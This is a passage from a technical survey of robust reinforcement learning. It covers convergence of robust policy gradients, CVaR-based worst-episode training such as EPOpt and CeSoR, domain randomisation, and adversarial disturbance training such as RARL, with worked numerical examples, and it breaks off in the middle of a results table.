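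The inner loop can use robust value iteration or gradient steps on the transition probabilities. Each sweep of value iteration reduces the error by the factor $\gamma$, so a search that starts from scratch needs about one more sweep at each policy update than at the previous one. The bound on the number of gradient steps grows as $1/\epsilon_t^2$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ it is about $1.4$ billion times larger after 100 policy updates. For large problems, Wang, Ho and Petrik replace the table of probabilities with the KL reweighting above and write $v$ as a weighted sum of state features. The adversary adjusts the feature weights and the values of $\eta$. The guarantee for the inner loop covers only the tabular version.

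Kitamura and colleagues disprove Wang, Ho and Petrik's claim that, for any compact uncertainty set, the double loop finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the global optimum after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates. The original proof requires subgradient dominance, which means that the gap between a policy's return and the optimal return is at most a constant times a measure of the remaining slope. Without this property, a policy can be stuck far from the optimum. The original proof bounds this gap by a sum that is never positive when costs are nonnegative, so the inequality can hold only at the optimum.

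Their counterexample has two models and three states: two ordinary states, left and right, and a costly state with a cost of 1. Under model 1, action 1 always leads to the left state. Action 2 leads from the left state to the costly state, and from the other two states to the right state. Model 2 swaps left and right. The agent starts in each ordinary state with probability 0.45 and in the costly state with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

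Always taking action 1 has a worst-case cost of 0.1, because the agent incurs a cost only if it starts in the costly state. Always taking action 2 has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Mixing the actions is worse than either, because action 1 keeps returning the agent to the state where action 2 has a high cost. Taking action 1 a tenth of the time raises the worst-case cost to 1.11, and taking it half the time raises it to 1.94. If gradient steps start from always taking action 2 and the step size is small, the policy therefore stays near that starting point indefinitely.

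| Uncertainty set | Does subgradient dominance hold? |
|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Yes |
| r-rectangular | Yes |
| s-rectangular | Unknown; Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that it does |
| Any set, if a penalty on the adversary makes the worst model unique for every policy | Yes |
| Finite list of models, one per episode | Not in general |

For a finite list of models, finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, even though the learner can evaluate every model and compute the subgradients efficiently. This hardness result applies to training on an ensemble of simulators. There is currently no valid proof that the gradient method converges globally in the s-rectangular case, the main target of Wang, Ho and Petrik, although robust value iteration solves that case.

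Kitamura and colleagues recover the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate where dominance holds, but their bound contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. "Global convergence" here means that at least one policy produced during training is near-optimal, not necessarily the last. The proof assumes a tabular policy with a separate probability for every state and action, episodes that can start in any state, and exact subgradients. Neural networks satisfy none of these assumptions in practice, and for them the gradient formula alone guarantees at most convergence to a point where the gradient is zero.

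The experiments in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* are consistent with the corrected theory. On 50 randomly generated problems of each size, the error relative to robust value iteration fell towards zero for both (s,a)- and s-rectangular sets. The version with a parameterised adversary also had a lower worst-case cost than ordinary policy gradient on an inventory problem.

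### How errors turn the gradient

A solution to the inner problem can give an accurate return but the wrong gradient. Suppose an agent always takes a safe action worth 8.5 and never takes the risky action from the running example, which is worth 9 under the nominal model and 7.93 in the worst case. The agent's return doesn't depend on the risky action's dynamics, so a model that leaves them nominal still solves the inner problem exactly. Under this model, however, the risky action is worth 0.5 more than the safe one, so the gradient increases its probability. If the model also used the worst-case dynamics for the risky action, that action would be worth 0.57 less than the safe one.

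Gradient-based inner loops are prone to this error because the derivative of the return with respect to a transition probability is proportional to how often the agent takes the action. Transitions after rare actions therefore barely move from their nominal values. In this example, the adversary must raise the bad outcome's probability above 0.15 before the gradient points in the right direction. In a one-decision problem with a tolerance of 0.01, the inner loop can leave the risky action's transitions near their nominal values until the policy takes that action about 0.9% of the time. The policy then keeps taking it at about that rate, which does little harm. But a network that shares weights across states can spread the mistake to states where the risky action does more harm.

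With rectangular sets, one can fix this directly by computing the worst-case backup for every action, including those the policy doesn't take. Kitamura and colleagues prove dominance for (s,a)- and r-rectangular sets using the fact that such action values exist.

Errors in a critic matter when they differ between actions. Adding the same number to every action value in a state doesn't change the gradient, because the action probabilities sum to one and so their gradients sum to zero. An error in the value of a single action can reverse the gradient's direction. With one-sample chi-square targets, the critic values the risky action at 9 instead of 8.05 (section 3) and so ranks it above the safe one. Excessive pessimism about uncertain actions has the opposite effect, making the agent avoid risks that are justified under the stated uncertainty set.

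### Actor-critic methods with an estimated worst case

Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, include the critic's error in their guarantee. They maximise the worst-case reward per step over an endless run, without discounting. Their critic estimates the robust action values $\hat Q$ from nominal samples, and the actor updates each state separately:

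$$\pi_{k+1}(\cdot \mid s) = \arg\max_{p} \Big\{ \zeta_k \sum_a p(a)\,\hat Q(s,a) - \lVert p - \pi_k(\cdot \mid s) \rVert^2 \Big\}.$$

The state distribution multiplies both terms in the exact robust policy step. It cancels only in the tabular case, where the actor therefore needs no samples from the worst-case dynamics.

Each update multiplies the distance to the best policy by $1 - 1/M$ and adds terms for the critic's error and the finite step size. The constant $M$ is the largest ratio of how often the optimal policy visits a state under some model in the set to how often another policy visits it under its own worst model. If $M = 100$, reducing the initial distance a hundredfold takes about 460 updates, and critic errors can accumulate to about 100 times their effect on a single update.

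The proof also requires the step size $\zeta_k$ to grow geometrically, which makes the actor increasingly greedy. If the two actions have values of 8.5 and 7.93, a step size of about 7 is enough to move all the probability to the better action in one update. If the critic ranks the actions wrongly, the policy switches completely to the worse one.

The method needs on the order of $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for contamination sets, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For total variation and Wasserstein sets, it needs on the order of $(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|)^2\varepsilon^{-2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Xu and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample every state-action pair, and a radius small enough that every policy keeps visiting all states under every model in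 the set.

A penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ makes the actor less sensitive to critic errors. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, subtract $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ at each step, where $\eta$ now sets the strength of the penalty and is not a dual variable. The best policy then has the form

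$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi^{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,a)}.$$

With a uniform reference policy and $\eta = 1$, the agent takes the risky action 36% of the time if the critic correctly values it at 7.93, and 62% of the time if the critic values it at 9. A greedy agent's rate would go from 0% to 100%. The agent is more stable than a greedy one, but even with a perfect critic it often takes the worse action unless $\eta$ is large or the reference policy is already good.

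Gu and colleagues' algorithm, DR-RPO, explores online in the linear models of section 5, with a total variation ball around each of the $d$ factors. Over $K$ episodes of length $H$, its average loss is of order $d^2H^2/\sqrt{K}$, the same as for the value-based DR-LSVI-UCB. For $d = 10$ and $H = 100$, this expression falls below 1 only after about $10^{12}$ episodes. They tested DR-RPO on a simulated linear problem, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform with deep networks.

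The robust natural actor-critic of Zhou and colleagues is closer to deep reinforcement learning. It uses a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in action probabilities rather than in weights. The actor fits a function to the critic's estimates of how much better each action is than average, then moves its weights in the direction given by the fit. Zhou and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the best robust policy, up to an error that depends on how well the critic and actor can represent the functions they fit. The result requires data that cover the states the optimal policy reaches under the worst dynamics.

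They tested neural versions on several MuJoCo tasks and on navigation with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and reported robust performance. The result for the integral-probability-metric version is hard to attribute to the uncertainty set, because that version's penalty doesn't change the actor's gradient on a continuing task (section 3).

### Differentiating through neural dynamics

If the learner has a differentiable model of the dynamics, it can compute how a disturbance early in an episode affects everything that follows. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, do this for systems in which the state $x_t$ changes continuously under a control $u_t$:

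$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = \bar f(t, x_t, u_t) + g_\xi(t, x_t, u_t).$$

The nominal dynamics are $\bar f$, and the adversary chooses the parameters $\xi$ of the disturbance $g_\xi$, which can be a neural network. The adversary keeps $\xi$ fixed for the whole episode, as in the version of the two-step task where the agent gets 1. The policy minimises the total cost, and the adversary maximises it.

The pathwise method simulates the state together with its sensitivity to each parameter. With 17 state variables and 10,000 policy weights, it tracks 170,000 extra numbers. The adjoint method runs the system forward once, then works backwards to compute how much a small change in the state at each moment would add to the final cost. This quantity, the costate $p_t$, gives the adversary's gradient as the integral of $p_t^\top \nabla_\xi f_\xi$, where $f_\xi = \bar f + g_\xi$.

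The backward equation printed in the paper omits the policy's reaction to the disturbed state. For example, if $dx/dt = \xi + u$ with $u = -x$, the state starts at 0 and the cost is the value of $x$ after one unit of time, then the derivative of the cost with respect to $\xi$ is $1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$, because the controller counteracts part of the disturbance. The printed equation gives 1. Adding the policy's response to the backward equation gives the correct derivative, as does the pathwise formula. An adversary whose gradient omits this response may choose the wrong disturbance, because it overestimates the effect of disturbances that the controller handles well.

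Veeravalli and colleagues prove that the error of their double loop shrinks by a constant factor per update with exact gradients, and that the method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples with sampled gradients. They assume smooth dynamics and separate dominance conditions for the policy and the adversary. In Kitamura and colleagues' counterexample, each model alone also satisfies a dominance condition for the policy, yet the worst-case cost has a bad local optimum. The double loop's guarantee therefore also requires a limit on how far the dynamics may change between the adversary's updates.

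In experiments on control problems with quadratic costs and neural-network dynamics, the continuous-time methods found better robust policies than discrete-time robust policy gradients. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) compares a neural policy with an exact solution. A network with one hidden layer learned a nearly deterministic policy whose form matched the known optimal control, a linear function of the state plus a constant. A walking robot's policy can't be checked this way because no exact solution exists for it.

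## Training on the worst episodes from an ensemble of simulators

A robust gradient needs data from the worst dynamics, which the nominal model doesn't supply. An engineer with an adjustable simulator can generate such data directly by changing its masses, friction or motor strength. Domain randomisation draws these parameters $\omega$ from a distribution $D$ at the start of each episode and maximises the average return:

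$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim D}\big[R(\pi, P_\omega)\big].$$

Any ordinary algorithm can train this way. Earlier ensemble methods fixed their set of simulators before training. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) credits much of the method's success to drawing new simulators throughout training. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) treats the simulator parameters as a hidden part of the state that stays fixed during an episode, the case where memory helps (section 1).

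A policy can have a high average return across simulators and still fail completely in a few of them. EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimisation; Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains only on the worst episodes.

### The EPOpt algorithm

Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw $N$ sets of simulator parameters from $D$.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each simulator, keeping its parameters fixed to the end.
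3. Find the threshold $q$ below which the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of the returns lie.
4. Discard every episode with a return above $q$.
5. Update the policy on the remaining episodes with an ordinary policy-gradient step.

For the last step, Rajeswaran and colleagues used TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the action probabilities. With $N = 240$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each update uses 24 episodes. With $\varepsilon = 1$, EPOpt keeps every episode and is the same as domain randomisation. Training begins with $\varepsilon = 1$ because using a small $\varepsilon$ from the start made learning unstable. With a small $\varepsilon$, early updates mostly penalised bad episodes and left the policy little chance to discover good ones.

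EPOpt can also adapt $D$ to the target system, such as a real robot. After the policy runs an episode there, the learner draws candidate parameters and computes the likelihood of the observed transitions under each. It weights the candidates by this likelihood and their prior probability, fits a new $D$ to them, and trains again. The simulator needs a noise model, since a deterministic one would give zero probability to any trajectory it doesn't reproduce exactly. As $D$ narrows, the policy loses robustness to parameters that have become unlikely.

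### What the selection rule optimises

Let $G$ be the return of an episode in which both the simulator's parameters and the chance events are random. The average over the kept episodes estimates the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of $G$, which is the mean of $G$ over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes. The objective that Rajeswaran and colleagues write down instead ranks simulators by their mean return and averages over the worst fraction of simulators, but a single episode per simulator isn't enough to determine its mean return.

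CVaR is also a worst case. Suppose an adversary gives each possible episode a weight $w$ between 0 and $1/\varepsilon$, with an average weight of 1. For any number $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}[wG] = y + \mathbb{E}[w(G-y)] \ge y - \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-G)_+\big],$$

because returns below $y$ have a weight of at most $1/\varepsilon$ and returns above it have a weight of at least 0. If no returns tie at the threshold, both sides are equal when $y = q$ and the adversary puts weight $1/\varepsilon$ on every episode below $q$ and none on the rest. Therefore

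$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(G) = \min_{\substack{0 \le w \le 1/\varepsilon \\ \mathbb{E}[w]=1}} \mathbb{E}[wG] = \max_y \Big\{ y - \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-G)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this adversary has one budget for the whole episode. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it can at most double an episode's probability. An adversary that could double a transition's probability at every step could multiply a 50-step path's probability by up to $2^{50}$. In the two-step task of section 1, every episode returns 1, so the CVaR is 1 at any $\varepsilon$, while the per-step worst case is 0.

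CVaR also differs from the minimum over parameters. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a simulator with probability 0.01 under $D$ can account for at most 10% of the objective, however badly the policy does there. The adversary can select unlucky episodes from simulators in which the policy usually does well. It can even favour episodes in which the agent's own random choices turned out badly, which an adversary that only changed the dynamics could not do.

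The best policy for CVaR generally depends on the rewards collected so far, as Luo and Delage (2026) explain in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. EPOpt's policy depends only on the current state, so EPOpt may be unable to represent the best policy.

### Ten simulators, one of them rare and catastrophic

Suppose nine ordinary simulators share a probability of 0.98, and a tenth, with an icy floor, has probability 0.02. The engineer can choose between three policies:

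- The fast policy returns 100 in the ordinary simulators and 0 on ice.
- The steady policy always returns 85.
- The variable policy also averages 85 in every simulator, but it returns 90 in nine episodes out of ten and 40 in the other, purely by chance.

| Objective | Fast | Steady | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, $\varepsilon = 1$ (average) | 98 | 85 | 85 |
| CVaR, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 96 | 85 | 80 |
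| CVaR, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 90 | 85 | 65 |
| CVaR, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 80 | 85 | 40 |
| CVaR, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 60 | 85 | 40 |
| CVaR, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | 0 | 85 | 40 |
| Lowest mean return in any simulator | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The steady policy does better than the fast one only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.13. If all ten simulators were equally likely, the threshold would be 0.67. The probabilities in $D$ therefore matter as much as $\varepsilon$, although they do not affect the minimum over simulators.

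Between the fast and variable policies, CVaR ranks the fast one higher for every $\varepsilon$ above 0.033, even though it fails completely on ice. Ranking simulators by their mean return would instead put the variable policy ahead at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, by 85 to 80.

### The Hopper and HalfCheetah experiments

In 2016, Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt on Hopper and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They drew torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia from normal distributions with upper and lower limits. Hopper's torso mass had a mean of 6, a standard deviation of 1.5, and limits of 3 and 9.

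When only the mass varied, policies trained with TRPO at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over if the mass changed slightly. EPOpt with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ worked across almost the whole range. In the comparison that varied all four parameters, training ran for 200 iterations, with $\varepsilon = 1$ for the first 100. The returns below come from a grid of Hopper parameters.

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
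|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 |
| EPOpt, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 |
| EPOpt, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 |
| EPOpt, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 |
| EPOpt, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 |
| EPOpt, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 |

Averaging over the ensemble tripled the 10th percentile of return, and training on the worst tenth of episodes doubled that while lowering the mean by 5%. The 5th percentile improved much less, so some parameter combinations remained difficult. Halving $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 raised the 5th percentile only slightly and lowered both the 10th percentile and the mean. The table doesn't include the lowest return on the grid, so it is better evidence of consistent performance than of good worst-case performance.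 On HalfCheetah, the policy trained with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ also did well across the parameter range.

To test adaptation, Rajeswaran and colleagues started Hopper with a distribution of simulated masses and frictions far from the target's true values. After five target episodes, the policy's return exceeded 2,500, roughly enough to hop forward for a full episode without falling. EPOpt had learned a good policy after 11 target episodes, whereas TRPO without a simulator would have needed more than 20,000. These counts exclude the simulated episodes that EPOpt uses between target episodes.

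### Bad luck and missing simulators

If a policy's bad episodes are mostly due to chance, EPOpt learns little about difficult dynamics from training on them. The variable policy's worst episodes, for example, come from all ten simulators in proportion to their probabilities. Engineers can detect this problem by comparing the simulator parameters of kept and discarded episodes. If they are similar, the ranking mostly reflects luck.

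Running several episodes in each simulator and ranking the simulators by average return reduces the effect of luck. With ten episodes in each of 24 simulators, the standard deviation due to luck falls from 15 to 4.7 for the variable policy. But 62% of such batches would not include the icy simulator, compared with 0.8% of batches that draw a simulator separately for each of the 240 episodes.

Selection also leaves few episodes to learn from, because only about $\varepsilon N$ of the $N$ sampled episodes contribute to the gradient, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. If the icy simulator had a probability of 0.001, 79% of batches of 240 episodes would miss it. The average return of the kept episodes would then look good for several iterations and drop suddenly whenever a batch included it.

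### When training ignores successful episodes

A policy trained only on its worst episodes can succeed often and still learn nothing from its successes. Greenberg et al. (2022) call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They demonstrate it in a maze where the agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and earns 16 for reaching the target. The short route passes a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard takes away 32 points on average. The long route is safe and has the best CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

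During training with a standard CVaR gradient, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these were among the worst 5%, the only episodes the gradient uses. In most updates, the agent wandered without reaching the target or the guard in all of the worst episodes, and each had a return of exactly $-32$. The gradient depends on the differences between these returns and the threshold, so it was zero. The warning signs are that all the worst episodes in a batch have identical returns and the policy stops changing, although some discarded episodes did well.

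Larger batches make this worse. If a fraction $\beta > \varepsilon$ of episodes share the same lowest return, the probability that training escapes within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\varepsilon)^2}.$$

For $\beta = 0.25$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 400 episodes per update, this is about $10^{-8}$ even after a million updates.

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, lowers $\varepsilon$ gradually from 1 over the first 80% of training so that the policy can learn from successes. It also learns which simulator conditions lead to low returns and samples them more often, so that the policy still trains on dangerous conditions while $\varepsilon$ is high. Importance weights correct for the changed sampling. If the icy simulator supplied half of the episodes instead of 2%, each of its episodes would need a weight of 0.04. The code limits weights to between 0.2 and 5, so ice would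 count as if it were five times as likely as it is.

In the maze, only the full method learned the long route. Lowering $\varepsilon$ gradually without the changed sampling led to the short route, as did starting from a policy trained on the average return. EPOpt starts at $\varepsilon = 1$, so it can reach the wrong solution when the best average policy and the best cautious policy are very different.

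In a driving task where the car in front braked hard in about 4% of episodes, CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than ordinary policy gradients. CeSoR needs control over the training conditions, which an adjustable simulator provides.

### Why the baseline matters

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from the returns to reduce noise. In ordinary training, subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient, but for CVaR the constant must be the threshold $q$. If $\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$ is the summed gradient of the log-probabilities of an episode's actions, the correct gradient is

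$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{G \le q\}\,(G-q)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{G \le q\}$ is 1 for kept episodes and 0 for the others. Using $G$ instead of $G - q$ adds $(q/\varepsilon)\,\nabla \Pr(G \le q)$, with $q$ held fixed. If returns are positive, this extra term pushes the policy to produce bad episodes more often.

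Rajeswaran and colleagues saw this effect on Hopper. They trained with a baseline at $\varepsilon = 1$ for 100 iterations, then switched to $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Without a baseline after the switch, performance fell quickly. Their baseline is a linear function fitted to the kept episodes, so it approximates the average return of those episodes. Because that average is below $q$, some of the bias remains. Greenberg and colleagues caution that TRPO-based versions like this one often use biased gradients and may lose the standard convergence guarantee.

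### Outside the sampled range

Reweighting can't add a simulator that has zero probability under $D$, so any robustness outside the sampled range comes from generalisation, not from the objective. When Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed Hopper's mass at 6 and varied only the other three parameters, the policy still worked over a broad range of masses, but it was less robust than one trained with varying mass.

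Widening the sampled parameter range isn't always enough. In an experiment with a simulated car in *SPiDR* (2025), domain randomisation still violated the safety constraint after a large increase in the range of a throttle parameter. Average costs during training also underestimated those in the test environments. Testing on held-out parameter values near and beyond the edges of the range can reveal a steep fall in performance just outside it, which is a sign that the policy depends on that range.

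### Taking the worst simulator at every step

Robust maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (robust MPO) uses the ensemble inside the critic's backup. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019), Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues run the agent only in the nominal simulator. For each transition, they calculate the next state $s'_i$ that each of three simulators would produce from the same state and action. The critic's target is

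$$r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2,3} Q(s'_i, a'_i),$$

where the current policy chooses each next action $a'_i$.

This approximates the (s,a)-rectangular worst case, so it is also extra pessimistic (section 1) and needs data on states that the nominal simulator rarely reaches (section 5). The simulators' probabilities don't matter, so ice would count fully even if it were very rare.

When the dynamics are random, this target is also too low on average, because a draw can be the lowest by chance rather than because its simulator has worse dynamics. If all three simulators matched the running example, the correct worst-case mean would be 9, but the lowest of three independent draws would average only 7.29. In deterministic MuJoCo tasks, only random next actions can cause this error.

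The soft-robust version replaces the minimum with an average. Its backup is the ordinary Bellman backup for a process that draws a new simulator at every step, so it offers no worst-case guarantee. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the exact robust and soft-robust operators are contractions, but this doesn't guarantee convergence when the critic is a neural network (section 4).

They trained each agent for 30,000 episodes on nine control tasks, repeated this five times, and tested on three unseen perturbations per task. The robust agent beat the ordinary one on all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary one on every task except Cheetah but did not outperform the robust agent. Giving the ordinary agent three times as many episodes didn't close the gap.

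The robust agent also clearly beat domain randomisation over the same three simulators on Cartpole and Pendulum, the two tasks on which Mankowitz and colleagues compared them. The comparison is narrow, however. On Pendulum, for example, the agents trained on pendulums of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres and were tested on pendulums of 1.5 to 1.7 metres, so the test mainly measured how well they were prepared for longer pendulums. The robust agent improved when the longest training length was moved closer to the test lengths.

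### Domain randomisation with an expectile critic

Expectile critics add caution without calculating several next states. Ordinary regression penalises errors in both directions equally and learns a mean. In *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues use an asymmetric squared error. If $u$ is the target minus the critic's prediction, the loss is

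$$\alpha\,u_+^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(-u)_+^2.$$

With $\alpha$ below 0.5, the loss penalizes predictions that are too high more than those that are too low, so the critic learns a value below the mean. The critic's loss as printed has the opposite sign inside, which would make the critic optimistic.

In the running example, $\alpha = 0.3$ gives 7.94, almost the same value as a KL ball of radius 0.05 gives. The expectile is the worst case over reweightings in which the largest weight is at most $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the smallest, a factor of 2.33 here. With deterministic rewards, one next state per transition is enough, because regression on many single targets converges to the expectile. This avoids the double-sampling problem of section 3.

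Like a KL ball, however, an exact expectile has no effect in a deterministic simulator (section 2). Clavier and colleagues combine the method with domain randomisation by averaging the expectile value over simulators, so their stated objective reduces to plain domain randomisation when the simulators are deterministic. But a critic trained without the simulator parameters as input receives different next states for similar state-action pairs, so its expectile gives more weight to the worse simulators at each step. This may explain gains that don't follow from the stated objective.

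The experiments covered 15 variants of five MuJoCo tasks, each with one to three uncertain parameters and ten training runs. The worst-case score was the lowest mean return on a grid of 10 to 1,000 parameter settings. The combined method beat plain domain randomisation in 10 variants and beat M2TD3, which trains an adversary to choose parameters, in 9.

Some of these differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty. Hopper with one uncertain parameter scored $640 \pm 200$ with the combined method and $620 \pm 450$ with M2TD3. Clavier and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ for the combined method. On Ant with two uncertain parameters, M2TD3 scored 4,130, the combined method 2,720 and plain domain randomisation 1,640. Plain randomisation had the higher average return in 7 of the 15 variants, so an engineer who cares only about the average may not need the expectile.

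### Worst-episode training since 2025

Recent work has focused on making CVaR gradients use more of the data. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen et al., 2025) keeps every episode but reduces returns above a cap $C$ to $C$. This follows from the second formula for CVaR, because for a fixed $y$ the policy that maximises the formula also maximises $\mathbb{E}[\min(G, y)]$. The correct cap is the $\varepsilon$-quantile of the best policy's returns. That quantile is unknown, so the algorithm tracks the current policy's quantile instead.

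That substitution can leave training stuck at the wrong policy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the fast policy in the ten-simulator example has a quantile of 100. With a cap of 100, it scores 98 and the steady policy scores 85, so a learner that starts with the fast policy would lower its score by switching. With a cap of 85, the fast policy scores only 83.3 and the steady policy still scores 85, so the steady policy is preferred. Mead and colleagues set a minimum for the cap, but this prevents only caps that are too low. They report consistent improvements over their baselines on tasks such as a betting game and a guarded maze, where the risk comes from chance rather than from differences between simulators.

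Luo and Delage instead add a term for the quantiles of the return at levels below $\varepsilon$. CVaR is the average of these quantiles, so the exact objective stays the same. A quantile has a Bellman equation, which lets the learner also use transitions from successful episodes. Luo and Delage report substantially better sample efficiency than the standard CVaR gradient.

Other papers do not maximise CVaR directly. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) describes updating directly from the CVaR-constrained gradient as fragile in practice, and trains four-legged robots using PPO with CVaR as a constraint. RAPO, the algorithm in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), builds an ensemble by scaling the dynamics and uses a KL dual to compute worst-case targets from it. Because the simulators differ,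 the KL adversary has several outcomes to reweight even if each simulator is deterministic.

Plain averaging remains common in robotics. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises the average return over its simulators and warns that a wider range of simulator parameters makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative. *Physical AI* (2026) describes an automatic version that widens each parameter's range once the policy performs well enough within the current one. It also recommends resampling each parameter as often as it changes in reality, so a robot's mass might stay fixed for an episode while wind gusts change during it.

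*GzDRL* (2026) shows how much averaging alone can achieve when balancing an inverted pendulum on a flying quadrotor, with mass, inertia and motor response times varying by up to 10%. Over 1,000 randomised episodes, the policy trained with fixed parameters averaged 440, and the one trained with randomised parameters averaged 643. But the standard deviation also rose, from 176 to 232, so the higher average doesn't show that the worst episodes improved.

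## Training against an adversary that disturbs the dynamics

EPOpt and domain randomisation train only on the simulators they sample. Adversarial training adds a second learner, which searches for the disturbance that lowers the agent's return most. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes adversaries that typically push the simulated body, add noise to the agent's actions, or occasionally take over control.

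### Disturbances chosen per step or per episode

Let $w$ be a disturbance from a bounded set $W$, such as all forces up to 10 newtons, and let $P(s' \mid s,a,w)$ be the next-state distribution that it produces. An adversary that observes the state at every step follows a policy $\nu(w \mid s)$, so the agent faces the dynamics

$$P_\nu(s' \mid s,a) = \int_W \nu(w \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,w)\,dw.$$

The set of all such dynamics passes Grand-Clément's test for s-rectangularity, because an adversary that follows one policy in some states and another policy in the rest is still following a policy. If the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing the disturbance, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If the disturbance stays fixed for the whole episode, the set fails the test, as it does when simulator parameters are fixed (section 2).

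A load swinging from a crane in the wind shows how much more harm a disturbance can do when it changes at every step. Let $x_t$ be the load's displacement after each half-swing, with $x_{t+1} = -x_t + w_t$ and $|w_t| \le 1$. If the load starts at rest, a constant wind never moves it further than 1. A wind of strength 1 that reverses with every half-swing adds 1 each time, so the displacement reaches 10 after ten half-swings. An adversary that chooses at every step is a good model of gusts, but it exaggerates the danger of an incorrectly estimated constant, such as a mass.

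In practice the adversary is a neural network that shares weights across states, so it can't represent every policy $\nu$. The agent therefore trains against a smaller set of policies than the stated one.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) used the idea from control theory that an error in the model acts like an extra force. If a robot's torso is one kilogram heavier than in the simulator and accelerates upwards at 5 m/s², the error has the same effect as an extra downward force of about 15 newtons on the torso. An adversary limited to 10 newtons could not reproduce this effect, and one that pushes only on the foot could not reproduce it exactly.

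Their method, RARL, treats training as a zero-sum game in which the agent $\mu$ receives the reward and the adversary $\nu$ receives its negative:

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\nu}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\Big].$$

Each iteration has two phases:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes with both players, and update the agent with TRPO. Repeat this $N_\mu$ times.
2. Hold the agent fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary with TRPO on the negated rewards. Repeat this $N_\nu$ times.

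Each player treats the other as part of the environment, so both use TRPO's ordinary loss. Pinto and colleagues motivate the method with CVaR and suggest that a stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile of returns. But RARL never computes a percentile, and the limit on the adversary's force has no fixed relation to the fraction $\varepsilon$ in CVaR. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pan, Seita and colleagues object that RARL accounts for catastrophes only through their effect on the expected return. They pair a risk-averse agent with a risk-seeking adversary and report substantially fewer crashes than for agents trained without an adversary.

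Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method. The table gives the return of the best policy in the undisturbed simulator, with one standard deviation.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
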